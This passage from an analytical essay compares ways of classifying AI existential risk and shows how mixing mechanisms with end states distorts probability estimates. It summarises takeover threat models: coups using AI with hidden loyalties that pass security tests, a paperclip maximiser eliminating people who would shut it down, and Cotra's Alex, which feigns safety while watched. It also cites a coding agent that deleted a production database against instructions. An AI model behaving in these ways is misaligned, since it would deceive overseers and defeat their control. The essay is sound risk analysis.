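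If AI systems did most of the work that governments and companies now depend on people to do, those institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation in states that live on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. The shift to AI could have this effect even if every system followed its instructions perfectly. Companies would hand over decisions because their rivals were doing so, and states would do the same for fear of falling behind.

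Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over an economy that mostly serves other purposes. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food, and may die out.

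To prevent this, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and speeding up democratic procedures. Most limits on AI would sacrifice some of its economic benefits, so companies and countries would have a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

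Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this story includes no effective opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements and political conflict long before people lost their influence.

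Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and think AI-assisted policing could stop protests before they became effective. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, since opponents would have to succeed while employers and governments still needed people. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the serious conflict he expects instead could give someone an opportunity to seize power.

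**A seizure of power by a small group.** Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how AI systems better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove that need. A head of state might replace soldiers with robots that obey only one person. The head of an AI company might have its models build successors with a hidden loyalty, and the military might later deploy those successors after they pass security tests. Or a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons or hack the army's robots. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the plotters might not need control of most of the armed forces.

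A coup in one country would disempower humanity only if the new rulers extended their power to the rest of the world and made it permanent. Forethought considers both possible. A country far ahead in AI might dominate all others, and its rulers could replace even their closest allies with loyal machines that preserved the rulers' goals indefinitely. Some humans would still be in charge, so this outcome counts as permanent disempowerment only if the term means that people in general lose their influence.

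Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several independent organisations. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. A powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, although government oversight and technically enforced contract terms are harder for one person to undo.

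A safeguard against one route can be useless against another, or even make it easier. The table shows the likely effects of three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Sudden AI takeover | Slow loss of influence | Seizure by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems reliably do what their operators want | Removes the main motive | Does not stop people from handing over decisions | Gives the group a dependable tool |
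| Strict limits on what AI systems can access | Removes opportunities | Helps if competitors accept the same limits | Helps unless the group sets the limits |
| Several organisations share the most advanced AI | Uncertain, since more organisations must keep it secure | May increase competitive pressure | Reduces the group's advantage |

### Sudden and slow catastrophes

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) classifies routes to existential catastrophe by how they unfold over time. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

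A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system whose effects reach almost every part of society and reinforce themselves. Kasirzadeh's example is an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires resources and eliminates people who might switch it off, and each gain in power makes the next one easier. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that each disrupt a particular part of society. The disruptions then interact, and each new one is harder to repair.

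Her accumulative example is set in 2040. Faked videos, hacked household devices and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too distracted by their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

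Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Jedlička also criticises her scenario for including feedback that makes the crisis worse but none that could halt it. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, but they don't change the ending.

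A catastrophe's speed does not determine its end state. The paperclip maker causes extinction suddenly, while a coup could disempower most of humanity just as suddenly. Among the slow processes, the 2040 scenario may end in irreversible collapse, Kulveit and colleagues' scenario can leave people comfortable but powerless, and people starve in Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy. Kasirzadeh's definition of the accumulative hypothesis mentions only collapse, though a slow process can end in other ways.

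How fast a catastrophe unfolds affects how to prevent it. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear weapons control. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of regulators who monitor different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

### Routes without a catastrophe

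The formula that Sienicki and Sienicki use for total risk divides the routes in another way, by whether a permanent end state (E) comes with a civilization-scale catastrophe (C):

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The formula is always true because every future either contains C or does not. It does not describe causes, so an analyst still has to explain how the catastrophe would lead to the permanent loss.

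This division differs from the one between sudden and slow routes. Kasirzadeh's 2040 crisis builds up slowly, but its blackouts and wars are a catastrophe. A bloodless coup could be over in a day without causing a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment need not include any acute disaster, and when it does not, all of its probability is in the last term.

Forecasters who drop that term set the probability of gradual disempowerment without a disaster to zero. They may not notice, because they have estimated only the probability of a catastrophe and the probability that it would be permanent. New evidence about gradual disempowerment cannot change their total, since none of their numbers represents it.

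Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI-related catastrophe occurs in 150 of 1,000 equally likely futures and that 60 of those 150 end in permanent loss. Another 40 futures reach a permanent end state without a catastrophe.

| Main route to permanent loss | Includes a catastrophe? | Futures out of 1,000 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent AI takeover | Yes | 40 |
| Other disasters, such as pandemics or cascading blackouts | Yes | 20 |
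| Gradual loss of influence | No | 30 |
| Bloodless seizure of power by a small group | No | 10 |

The chance of permanent loss given a catastrophe is 60 out of 150, or 40%. The total is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.04, or 10%. Leaving out the last term would lower the total to 6% and omit the second most common route in the table.

### Evidence against one route

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues against one version of sudden takeover, in which a superintelligent system gains decisive power within minutes to a couple of weeks. The system would need to have the necessary knowledge already or acquire it quickly, and then turn it into control just as fast. If it had to invent new physical technology, it would need experiments, and greater intelligence would not make each experiment run faster.

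Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed about 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and about 9 when each test took 1. The simulation illustrates the argument but does not independently support it, because Luuk fixed the time per test in advance.

Luuk recognises that this obstacle leaves two other fast routes open. A dangerous system, such as an automated weapon, might already exist behind weak access controls. Or the AI might gain power by purely digital means, where tests are quick. Compulsory approval steps could slow the AI there, and in the digital simulation they cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Slow experiments also do little to stop a takeover that takes several years, and they do not prevent a gradual handover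 of decisions or a coup that uses existing weapons.

In the invented example, suppose that half of the 40 takeover futures depend on rapid physical invention and that slow experiments rule out those 20. Permanent loss then occurs in 80 of the remaining 980 futures, so the total risk falls from 10% to about 8%. The excluded route accounted for a fifth of the risk, but the risk falls by slightly less than that because each remaining future, including the 80 with permanent loss, becomes a little more likely.

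A long halt in AI progress would make all three routes to disempowerment less likely, because each depends on AI systems that can do a wide range of important work at least as well as people. Proof that AI systems would never seek power for themselves would have a narrower effect. Even if it eliminated all 40 takeover futures in the example, 60 of the remaining 960 would still end in permanent loss.

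## How published classifications mix the axes or keep them apart

The invented futures in the previous sections are easy to count because each has a single end state and a known route to it. Many published classifications mix the axes in one list, so they can't be used to count futures in this way.

### Outcomes listed among sources

Clarke's (2022) post *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* sorts the ways AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), but its categories are not all based on the same criterion. Clarke called the post a quick attempt and invited improvements.

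| Clarke's category | What it covers | Question the name answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking AI | AI systems gain and keep power to pursue their own objectives | Why it starts and how it harms |
| AI-enabled dystopia | Humanity gets stuck far short of its potential | How it ends |
| Deployment of technology that causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | AI-assisted pathogens, full-scale nuclear war | How it harms and how it ends |
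| More likely or more severe conflict | New weapons, automated military decisions | How it harms |
| Degraded epistemic processes | Persuasion tools, falling trust in all information | How it harms |
| S-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) from conflict between AI systems | Threats to create digital minds that suffer | How it harms and how bad it is |

Dystopia differs from the other routes because several of them could lead to it. Clarke describes three versions. In stable totalitarianism, a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else for a very long time. In value erosion, competition leaves humanity essentially powerless even though nobody explicitly loses control to AI. In a "lame" future, society uses AI to lock in mediocre values or institutions. Clarke matches these, in order, to Ord's dystopias that a few people enforce, that nobody wants, and that most people want.

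Value erosion leaves people without power, and Clarke says misaligned power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity, so the same end state appears on two branches of the chart under different names. A war's place on the chart depends on its outcome, so nobody could classify it until it was over. Clarke treats conflict as a risk factor, meaning something that weakens humanity's ability to handle other dangers, unless the conflict itself causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse, in which case it moves to the branch for dangerous technology.

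A commenter on the post thought "AI-enabled dystopia" was broad enough to cover almost everything on the chart and proposed "long-term AI misuse" instead. The new name describes a cause, but the commenter kept value erosion under it, and competitive pressure can erode values without anyone misusing AI. Clarke agreed with most of the suggestions and conceded that the boundary between a source of existential risk and a risk factor is fuzzy.

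Classifications of less extreme AI harms also mix the axes. The AI auditing company Eticas grades deployed systems for harms such as discrimination and leaks of personal data. A paper on its method, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and argues that most of them mix risks, mechanisms and causes. Its example is a list that puts "dataset bias" (a mechanism) next to "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause). An auditor has to know what to measure, where to look for it and what to recommend, and a flat list does not show which entries serve which purpose. The paper compares the distinction to the one doctors make between diseases, symptoms and treatments.

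Their own taxonomy defines each risk as a harm and separately lists the ways it can surface. Even so, the categories are hard to keep apart. Their example treats dataset bias as a mechanism, but the same passage gives unrepresentative training data, which is nearly the same thing, as an example of a cause. A step in the middle of a causal chain is both an effect of earlier steps and a cause of later ones, so its label depends on where the classifier starts.

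Severity is also hard to separate from mechanism. In tests, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its context in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas scored these results 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. If the model had instead recited addresses memorized in training, the 51% result would have scored 5, because the top band starts at 30% for memorized data and 60% for data in the context. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by saying that users who enter personal data have some awareness of the exposure, while people whose data a model has memorized have none.

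### A scale of damage with extinction at the top

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote for the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades losses of control over AI by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. An event that is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion is a "deviation". In one example, an AI coding system deleted a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

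The grades come from a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 were bounded, and the four strict ones all ended in human extinction.

The graph of these scenarios has axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues found persistence so hard to price that they used the same cost estimate for both. Every scenario therefore has equal scores on the two axes, and the graph contains no more information than a single line of costs. It cannot show that engineers fixed a ruinous blackout within a month or that a low-cost handover of authority is irreversible. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and suggest that later work could use effects on health or wellbeing.

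The review defines strict loss of control as any existential catastrophe in Ord's sense but applies the term only to extinction, because it leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. The scale therefore has no place for people who live on for centuries without any control over their future, although theirs is the most literal loss of control.

The playbook also sorts the 12 scenarios into "threat categories". Four are human extinction, two are disruptions of critical infrastructure, two are engineered pandemics, and one each is war, cybersecurity, economic disruption and human manipulation. Stix and colleagues say that they sorted scenarios by outcome because most had several mechanisms, often cascading, that could not be separated consistently. But the list mixes outcomes with mechanisms, since a pandemic is an outcome only if the scenario ends there. In a footnote, they suggest that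 the four extinction scenarios might be better categorized by the event immediately before extinction. That change would turn the list into one of mechanisms, and some of the four might then move to the pandemic or war categories.

### Classifications that separate the axes

Michael Aird's *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* explicitly separates mechanisms from end states. It gathers schemes that describe how a catastrophe unfolds, including the division into origin, scaling and endgame. It excludes Ord's distinction between extinction, collapse and dystopia, which Aird considers important but "a separate matter".

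In 2022, researchers at DeepMind placed published threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, in a grid with one axis for the technical cause of misalignment and another for the path to existential risk. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers specified its task. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in other situations. The path can be power-seeking by misaligned systems or harmful interaction among many systems. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a later post on LessWrong, criticised the grid for describing some technical causes inadequately.

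Every threat model in the grid ends in a single category, "x-risk", whatever its cause and path. The threat models themselves are more specific. The companion post to the grid, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises a report in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the argument about power-seeking AI into six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones. The fourth is that some AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith therefore gives separate probabilities for the damage, the end state and the judgment about how much humanity has lost. His total of about 5% by 2070 is an estimate of existential catastrophe through disempowerment. None of the six claims is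 specifically about extinction, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, predates most of this work and covers global catastrophes in general. It classifies them by which critical system breaks down, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent or limit it. If a large asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it (failed prevention), the impact throws up dust (spread), which blocks sunlight and ruins harvests (critical system).

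Asking these questions separately is useful because scenarios with different causes can share a mechanism. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all darken the sky and starve people, so food production that needs little sunlight would help against all three. Someone who planned for each cause alone might never find that investment worthwhile. The question about prevention separates scenarios that otherwise look the same, such as a pandemic that vets missed for lack of funding and one that began with a laboratory escape.

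Avin and colleagues' classification has no axis for the end state. They describe severe cases as ones that could kill a significant portion of humanity and leave the survivors more vulnerable. The critical systems affected partly indicate the end state, since a breakdown of the food supply suggests collapse or extinction. But the scheme fits gradual disempowerment badly. A system counts as critical if disturbing it could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, and an automated economy might keep every such system running while people lost their say in how it ran.

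Chin's division into hazards, events and consequences comes closer to covering the whole chain. The table lists all six risks to which Chin applies it.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and loss of life |
| Cyber offence | A model with hacking capabilities | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, more international conflict |
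| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between countries | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

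The columns separate causes from results, but the last one lists extinction, which is an end state, alongside war and damaged infrastructure, which are intermediate conditions that humanity might recover from. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or many cause it, but none of the seven concerns humanity's final condition.

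Chin gives each risk only one pathway and assigns no probabilities or severities, and the paper lists both as limitations. Readers could mistake an illustrative row for a definition. For example, Chin equates sudden loss of control with AI takeover, and the row for it ends in extinction, so a reader could conclude that a takeover always kills everyone. Chin's own historical comparison, the Chilean coup of 1973, suggests otherwise. The military overthrew Salvador Allende's elected government within a day and ruled for 17 years. The regime killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands, but the country survived and eventually returned to democracy.

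Nuclear engineers and aerospace companies have long used probabilistic risk assessment to trace sequences of events that could lead to various disasters, such as damage to a reactor core, and to estimate how likely and how harmful each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. Its pathways start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and end in an "impact domain", the part of the world that suffers the harm, such as individuals, society or the biosphere.

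Assessors estimate likelihood and severity separately. The framework's workbook then converts the estimates into risk levels and aggregates them in a report card. Since nobody has failure statistics for advanced AI, assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. They split complicated scenarios into parts they can judge individually and record the uncertainty at each step, so that a critic can see which assumption produced a high or low result.

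Wisakanto and colleagues let their categories overlap on purpose, because strict boundaries would make assessors miss interactions between hazards. The overlap helps assessors find dangers, but anyone calculating a total has to check that each scenario is counted only once. The impact domains also record where harm lands but not whether humanity recovers, so the classification would still need a separate entry for the end state of each pathway.

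### A threshold and a list in California law

Laws have to settle in advance which events count, and California's SB 53 does so by combining two of the questions. In the wording given by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

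- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition keeps severity and mechanism apart because an event has to pass a test for each. The damage threshold measures severity, and the three kinds of conduct describe mechanisms. According to the committee, an earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and the legislature folded that definition into this one. The law also excludes some harms whatever their size, including harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and harm from the federal government's lawful activities. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

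The definition does not distinguish risks by end state. A pathogen that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone pose the same kind of risk under it, as long as an AI model gave expert help with both. This is sensible for a law that mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit such risks, since they should start well before extinction is in prospect. But it also leaves out some of the worst outcomes. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, involves no single incident, and a bloodless coup with obedient AI would probably not qualify either, because nobody need die and the model does not evade anyone's control.

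Elsewhere the statute does mix its categories. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A model that escaped its developer's control and killed 60 people would fit both descriptions. The overlap doesn't affect the duty to report, which applies if any one description fits. But from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish aggregated information about these incidents every year, and if it counts them by category, it will have to decide where such a case belongs.

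### Where the separation breaks down

Some words and events belong on two axes at once, even in a careful classification. "Takeover" is the most common example. It can mean the event in which AI systems seize power or the later state in which they hold it. In Chile, the coup was the event and the dictatorship was the state that followed. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover may mean either. If AI systems seized power but lost it a week later, that would be a takeover in the first sense but hardly in the second.

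"Loss of control" is ambiguous in the same way. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025 adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that the deleted database would count under a literal reading of the European definition but not under the report's. They doubt that the code was meant to include such small failures.

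The ambiguity goes away if "takeover" refers only to the event, as it does when AI takeover is defined as a seizure of effectively all power. Takeover and disempowerment still overlap, because people by definition have no meaningful influence immediately after such a seizure. Evidence can bear on how long the disempowerment lasts and whether people survive it, but not on whether it at first follows a takeover.

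Collapse is difficult to classify for a different reason, because it can be an end state at one time and a mechanism later. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a nuclear war after which civilization never recovers and a later disaster kills the survivors. The collapse would be classified as the outcome until that disaster, and then as part of what killed everyone. Doctors face the same problem when kidney failure is both a result of diabetes and a cause of death, and they solve it by recording the sequence on the death certificate.

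The boundary between cause and mechanism is not always clear either. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the usual division between misuse and misalignment will matter less as AI systems become agents. In his view, people will then misuse an AI mostly by telling it to do something on its own, and a system carrying out a criminal's plan will behave like one pursuing its own goals.

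Ngo's argument supports the idea that one mechanism can have several causes, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the cause is worth recording. The cause may not matter for containment, since the same monitoring and shutdown procedures would apply to both systems. It does matter for prevention, because checks on customers can stop a criminal but can't change a goal that a system acquired in training. Some cases will not fit a single label. If a user tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can and the agent steals, the user's recklessness and the agent's goals both contributed. Critch and Tsimerman's rule of filing an event under the earliest category that fits would classify the case without settling how much each contributed.

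The axes are hardest to separate when an AI system's goals affect both the mechanism and the end state. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a company trains a model called Alex on human feedback. Alex learns to appear safe while people are in control and seeks power when their control slips. Whether it wants to maximize its reward or has picked up some other goal, it has reason to defend itself against people who try to regain control, perhaps by eliminating them. The same motive that makes Alex take power also makes extinction more likely afterwards. Greenblatt's estimates reflect the opposite effect, since a system that cares slightly about humans might take over less violently and then spare the survivors.

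A classification that treated mechanism and end state as independent, like the rows and columns of a multiplication table, would therefore give wrong results.

### Dated end states and conditional probabilities

Most of these difficulties become manageable if every end state has a date. "Collapse" becomes "collapsed in 2050", which is compatible with "extinct in 2100". A takeover in 2040 is an event, recorded separately from the condition of humanity in 2050. The following table uses invented figures to show how the entries for two dates fit together.

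| Condition in 2050 | Futures out of 1,000 | Of these, extinct by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 10 | 10 |
| Collapsed | 20 | 5 |
| Disempowered | 40 | 10 |
| None of these | 930 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 35 |

The chance of extinction is 1% by 2050 and 3.5% by 2100, and both forecasts are correct. In the row for collapse, 20 futures have collapse as their end state in 2050. In five of those 20 (25%), collapse has become part of the route to extinction by 2100. Adding the 2% chance of collapse in 2050 to the 3.5% chance of extinction by 2100 would count those five futures twice.

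Conditional probabilities also show how the axes depend on one another. In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000 futures contain a pandemic that threatens civilization, and five of those end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Suppose that people started 80 of the pandemics, by accident or on purpose, and AI systems with misaligned goals started the other 20. Suppose also that four of the five permanent losses followed pandemics started by AI systems. The chance of permanent loss is then 5% across all the pandemics, but 20% for those started by AI systems and 1.25% for those started by people.

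A safeguard that prevented half of the AI-started pandemics would prevent ten pandemics and, on average, two permanent losses. Someone who applied the 5% average to those ten would expect the safeguard to prevent only half a loss, and would undervalue it by a factor of four.

Dates and conditional probabilities leave several problems open, including which date to choose. An early date misses slow processes such as gradual disempowerment, while a very late one fails to distinguish between futures, because humanity will eventually die out whatever happens with AI. Reporting two or three dates helps, but people who care about different timescales will still choose different ones.

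An end state that holds on a given date may still be temporary. People who are disempowered in 2050 might regain their influence by 2080, and choosing a later date leaves the same problem. A forecaster therefore also needs to estimate the chance that each dated end state never reverses, and no one will be able to check that estimate within any fixed period.

The conditional probabilities are also guesses, because nobody has observed an AI takeover or human extinction. Splitting one guess into five smaller ones lets critics see which they reject, but it does not make the overall estimate more accurate.

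Finally, a conditional probability describes what tends to occur together, which may differ from what would happen if someone intervened. The calculation for the safeguard assumed that an AI system makes no further attempt if its pandemic fails. That is reasonable for a laboratory accident, which has no goal to pursue by other means. But a system like Alex might turn to drones or a cyberattack instead, so some of the futures in which the safeguard seemed to prevent extinction could end in extinction anyway. To estimate how many, a forecaster has to model the system's goals and remaining options, which tables of past frequencies or present guesses don't contain.

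## How mixing the axes distorts probability estimates

A forecaster can hold consistent beliefs about AI and still publish a total that is more than twice too high by adding up answers to different questions. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical forecaster's beliefs about the world in 2100. Each entry is the joint probability, in percent, of a mechanism and an end state.

| Main mechanism | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Irreversible collapse | Recovery | Total |
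|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Forcible AI takeover | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Gradual handover of decisions | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 30 |

The forecaster assigns each future to one main mechanism, except for the 70% of futures in which none of the three occurs. Recovery after a takeover means people won their power back, and recovery after a handover means they took the decisions back after serious harm.

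### Adding up a mixed list

Suppose someone asks the forecaster for the main risks, and the forecaster answers "pandemic 10%, takeover 8%, extinction 3%, disempowerment 10%". All four figures match the table, but their sum, 31%, is not the probability of any event.

The chance that at least one item on the list occurs is 24%. Pandemics and takeovers contribute 18 percentage points. Extinction has a probability of 3%, but 2.5 points of that already fall under those two mechanisms, so it adds only 0.5. Disempowerment has a probability of 10%, but 4.5 points of that also fall under them, so it adds 5.5. Adding up the listed probabilities gives 31% because it counts the 7 overlapping points twice.

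The existential risk is 14.5%, the sum of the first three columns. The 24% figure is higher because it includes 9.5 points in which humanity recovers, 8 after pandemics and 1.5 after takeovers. The 31 points therefore consist of 14.5 points of permanent loss, 9.5 points of recoverable disaster and 7 points of double counting.

Sticking to one axis avoids the problem. The row totals add up to 30%, the chance that any of the mechanisms occurs, and the three permanent end states add up to 14.5%. The forecaster still has to include every entry, since leaving out collapse would lower the end-state total to 13%.

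End states can also overlap, depending on how a forecaster defines them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the permanent loss of human agency, defined broadly, includes extinction, since dead people have no influence. Under that definition, the forecaster would report 13% for loss of agency instead of 10%, and adding the 3% for extinction would count extinction twice. They therefore do not calculate existential risk by adding the probabilities of the three end states.

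Multiplying the chances of avoiding each end state can also give the wrong total risk. If those chances are 97%, 90% and 98.5%, their product is 86%, which implies a 14% risk. This is close to 14.5%, the sum of the three risks, only because the risks are small. If extinction and disempowerment each had a 40% chance and could not both happen, the total would be 80%, but multiplying would give 64%. Multiplying is valid only if the end states are independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming this because end states can overlap and share causes.

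### Reading a mechanism as an end state

Someone who reads "pandemic 10%" as "extinction 10%" overstates the forecaster's extinction estimate by a factor of 20, because the forecaster assigns only 0.5 of those 10 percentage points to pandemics that end in extinction. The same mistake overstates extinction by a factor of 4 for takeover and 24 for gradual handover, so no single correction factor would fix all three.

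The opposite mistake is to treat the 3% for extinction as the whole risk, which leaves out the 11.5% probability that people survive but suffer a permanent loss. A third mistake is to quote a conditional probability as a joint one. In the table, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, so the forecaster could correctly say "extinction is 25% likely if AI takes over". A headline that dropped the "if" would report 25%, when the joint probability of takeover and extinction is 2%.

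### When mechanisms overlap

The table assigns each future one main mechanism, but an AI system might use a pandemic to take over. Suppose this happens in 3 of the 8 percentage points assigned to takeover, with 1 point ending in extinction, 1 in disempowerment, 0.5 in collapse and 0.5 in recovery. A forecaster who counted every future with an engineered pandemic would then report 13% for pandemics instead of 10%, and 1.5% for a pandemic with extinction instead of 0.5%, even though their beliefs about the world had not changed.

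The probabilities of the three mechanisms would now add up to 33%, although the chance that at least one occurs is still 30%. The probabilities in the mixed list would add up to 34%, although the chance that at least one of its items occurs is still 24%.

The column totals don't change, because each future still has only one end state in 2100. Two forecasters who agreed about everything could publish different figures for "pandemic risk" if they filed takeovers by pandemic under different mechanisms, but their figures for extinction would match. A forecaster who needs the breakdown by mechanism can give the overlap its own row: 10 points for pandemics alone, 5 for takeovers without a pandemic, 3 for takeovers by pandemic and 12 for handovers, for the same total of 30.

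### Christiano's overlapping figures

Christiano published an unusually detailed set of estimates in 2023, after people had misinterpreted some figures he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete) at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years at 46%. He called these best guesses and said his answers varied from day to day.

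The three figures add up to 88%, but they overlap, and Christiano gave enough detail to separate them. Of the 20 points for mass death, 11 come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The 46% consists of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 points for mass death without takeover, and 15 points for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments.

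| | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Most humans do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Other irreversible damage | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 46 |

None of these entries is an estimate of extinction alone. By "most" Christiano meant more than half, and humanity might recover from a war that killed 60% of people. He conceded that it was imprecise to treat mass death without takeover as roughly equivalent to extinction, though he thought the two were close. If they are not, the 46% is a little too high.

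Dividing the first row's 11 points by 22 gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people. This seems to be a minimum, because the 11 points appear to cover only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no stated deadline. If another 3% of futures contained a takeover that kills most people later, the chance that a takeover ever kills most people would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. Christiano said that nearly all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years. This makes the mismatch smaller but does not remove it, because a takeover in the ninth year could kill most people in the twelfth.

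The ten-year period also begins when powerful AI arrives, so "20% within ten years" does not mean 20% by 2033. It is unclear how much of the 9% counts as risk "from AI". Christiano thought AI might speed up technological change so much that something else killed people soon afterwards, and he would not call those deaths "from AI". A forecaster who classifies risks by initiating cause might leave out some of those 9 points, while one who asks only whether people survive would include them all.

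*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Christiano at 50% for the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The list comes from Wikipedia, which defines the figures as probabilities of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Fifty percent is a fair rounding of Christiano's 46%, but that figure covers irreversible damage of any kind. His closest figure to extinction from loss of control is 11%, for takeovers that kill most people, so the list overstates the risk he gave by a factor of more than four.

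*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports Ord's best-known estimate as a one in six (about 17%) chance of human extinction by 2100, alongside an average forecast of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from users of the prediction site Metaculus. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, over about a century. Some of the gap between 5% and 17% therefore exists because the two estimates are for different outcomes. The same is true of the shares that the paper attributes to AI, about 3 percentage points of the Metaculus forecast and 10 of Ord's estimate.

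### Mismatched time horizons

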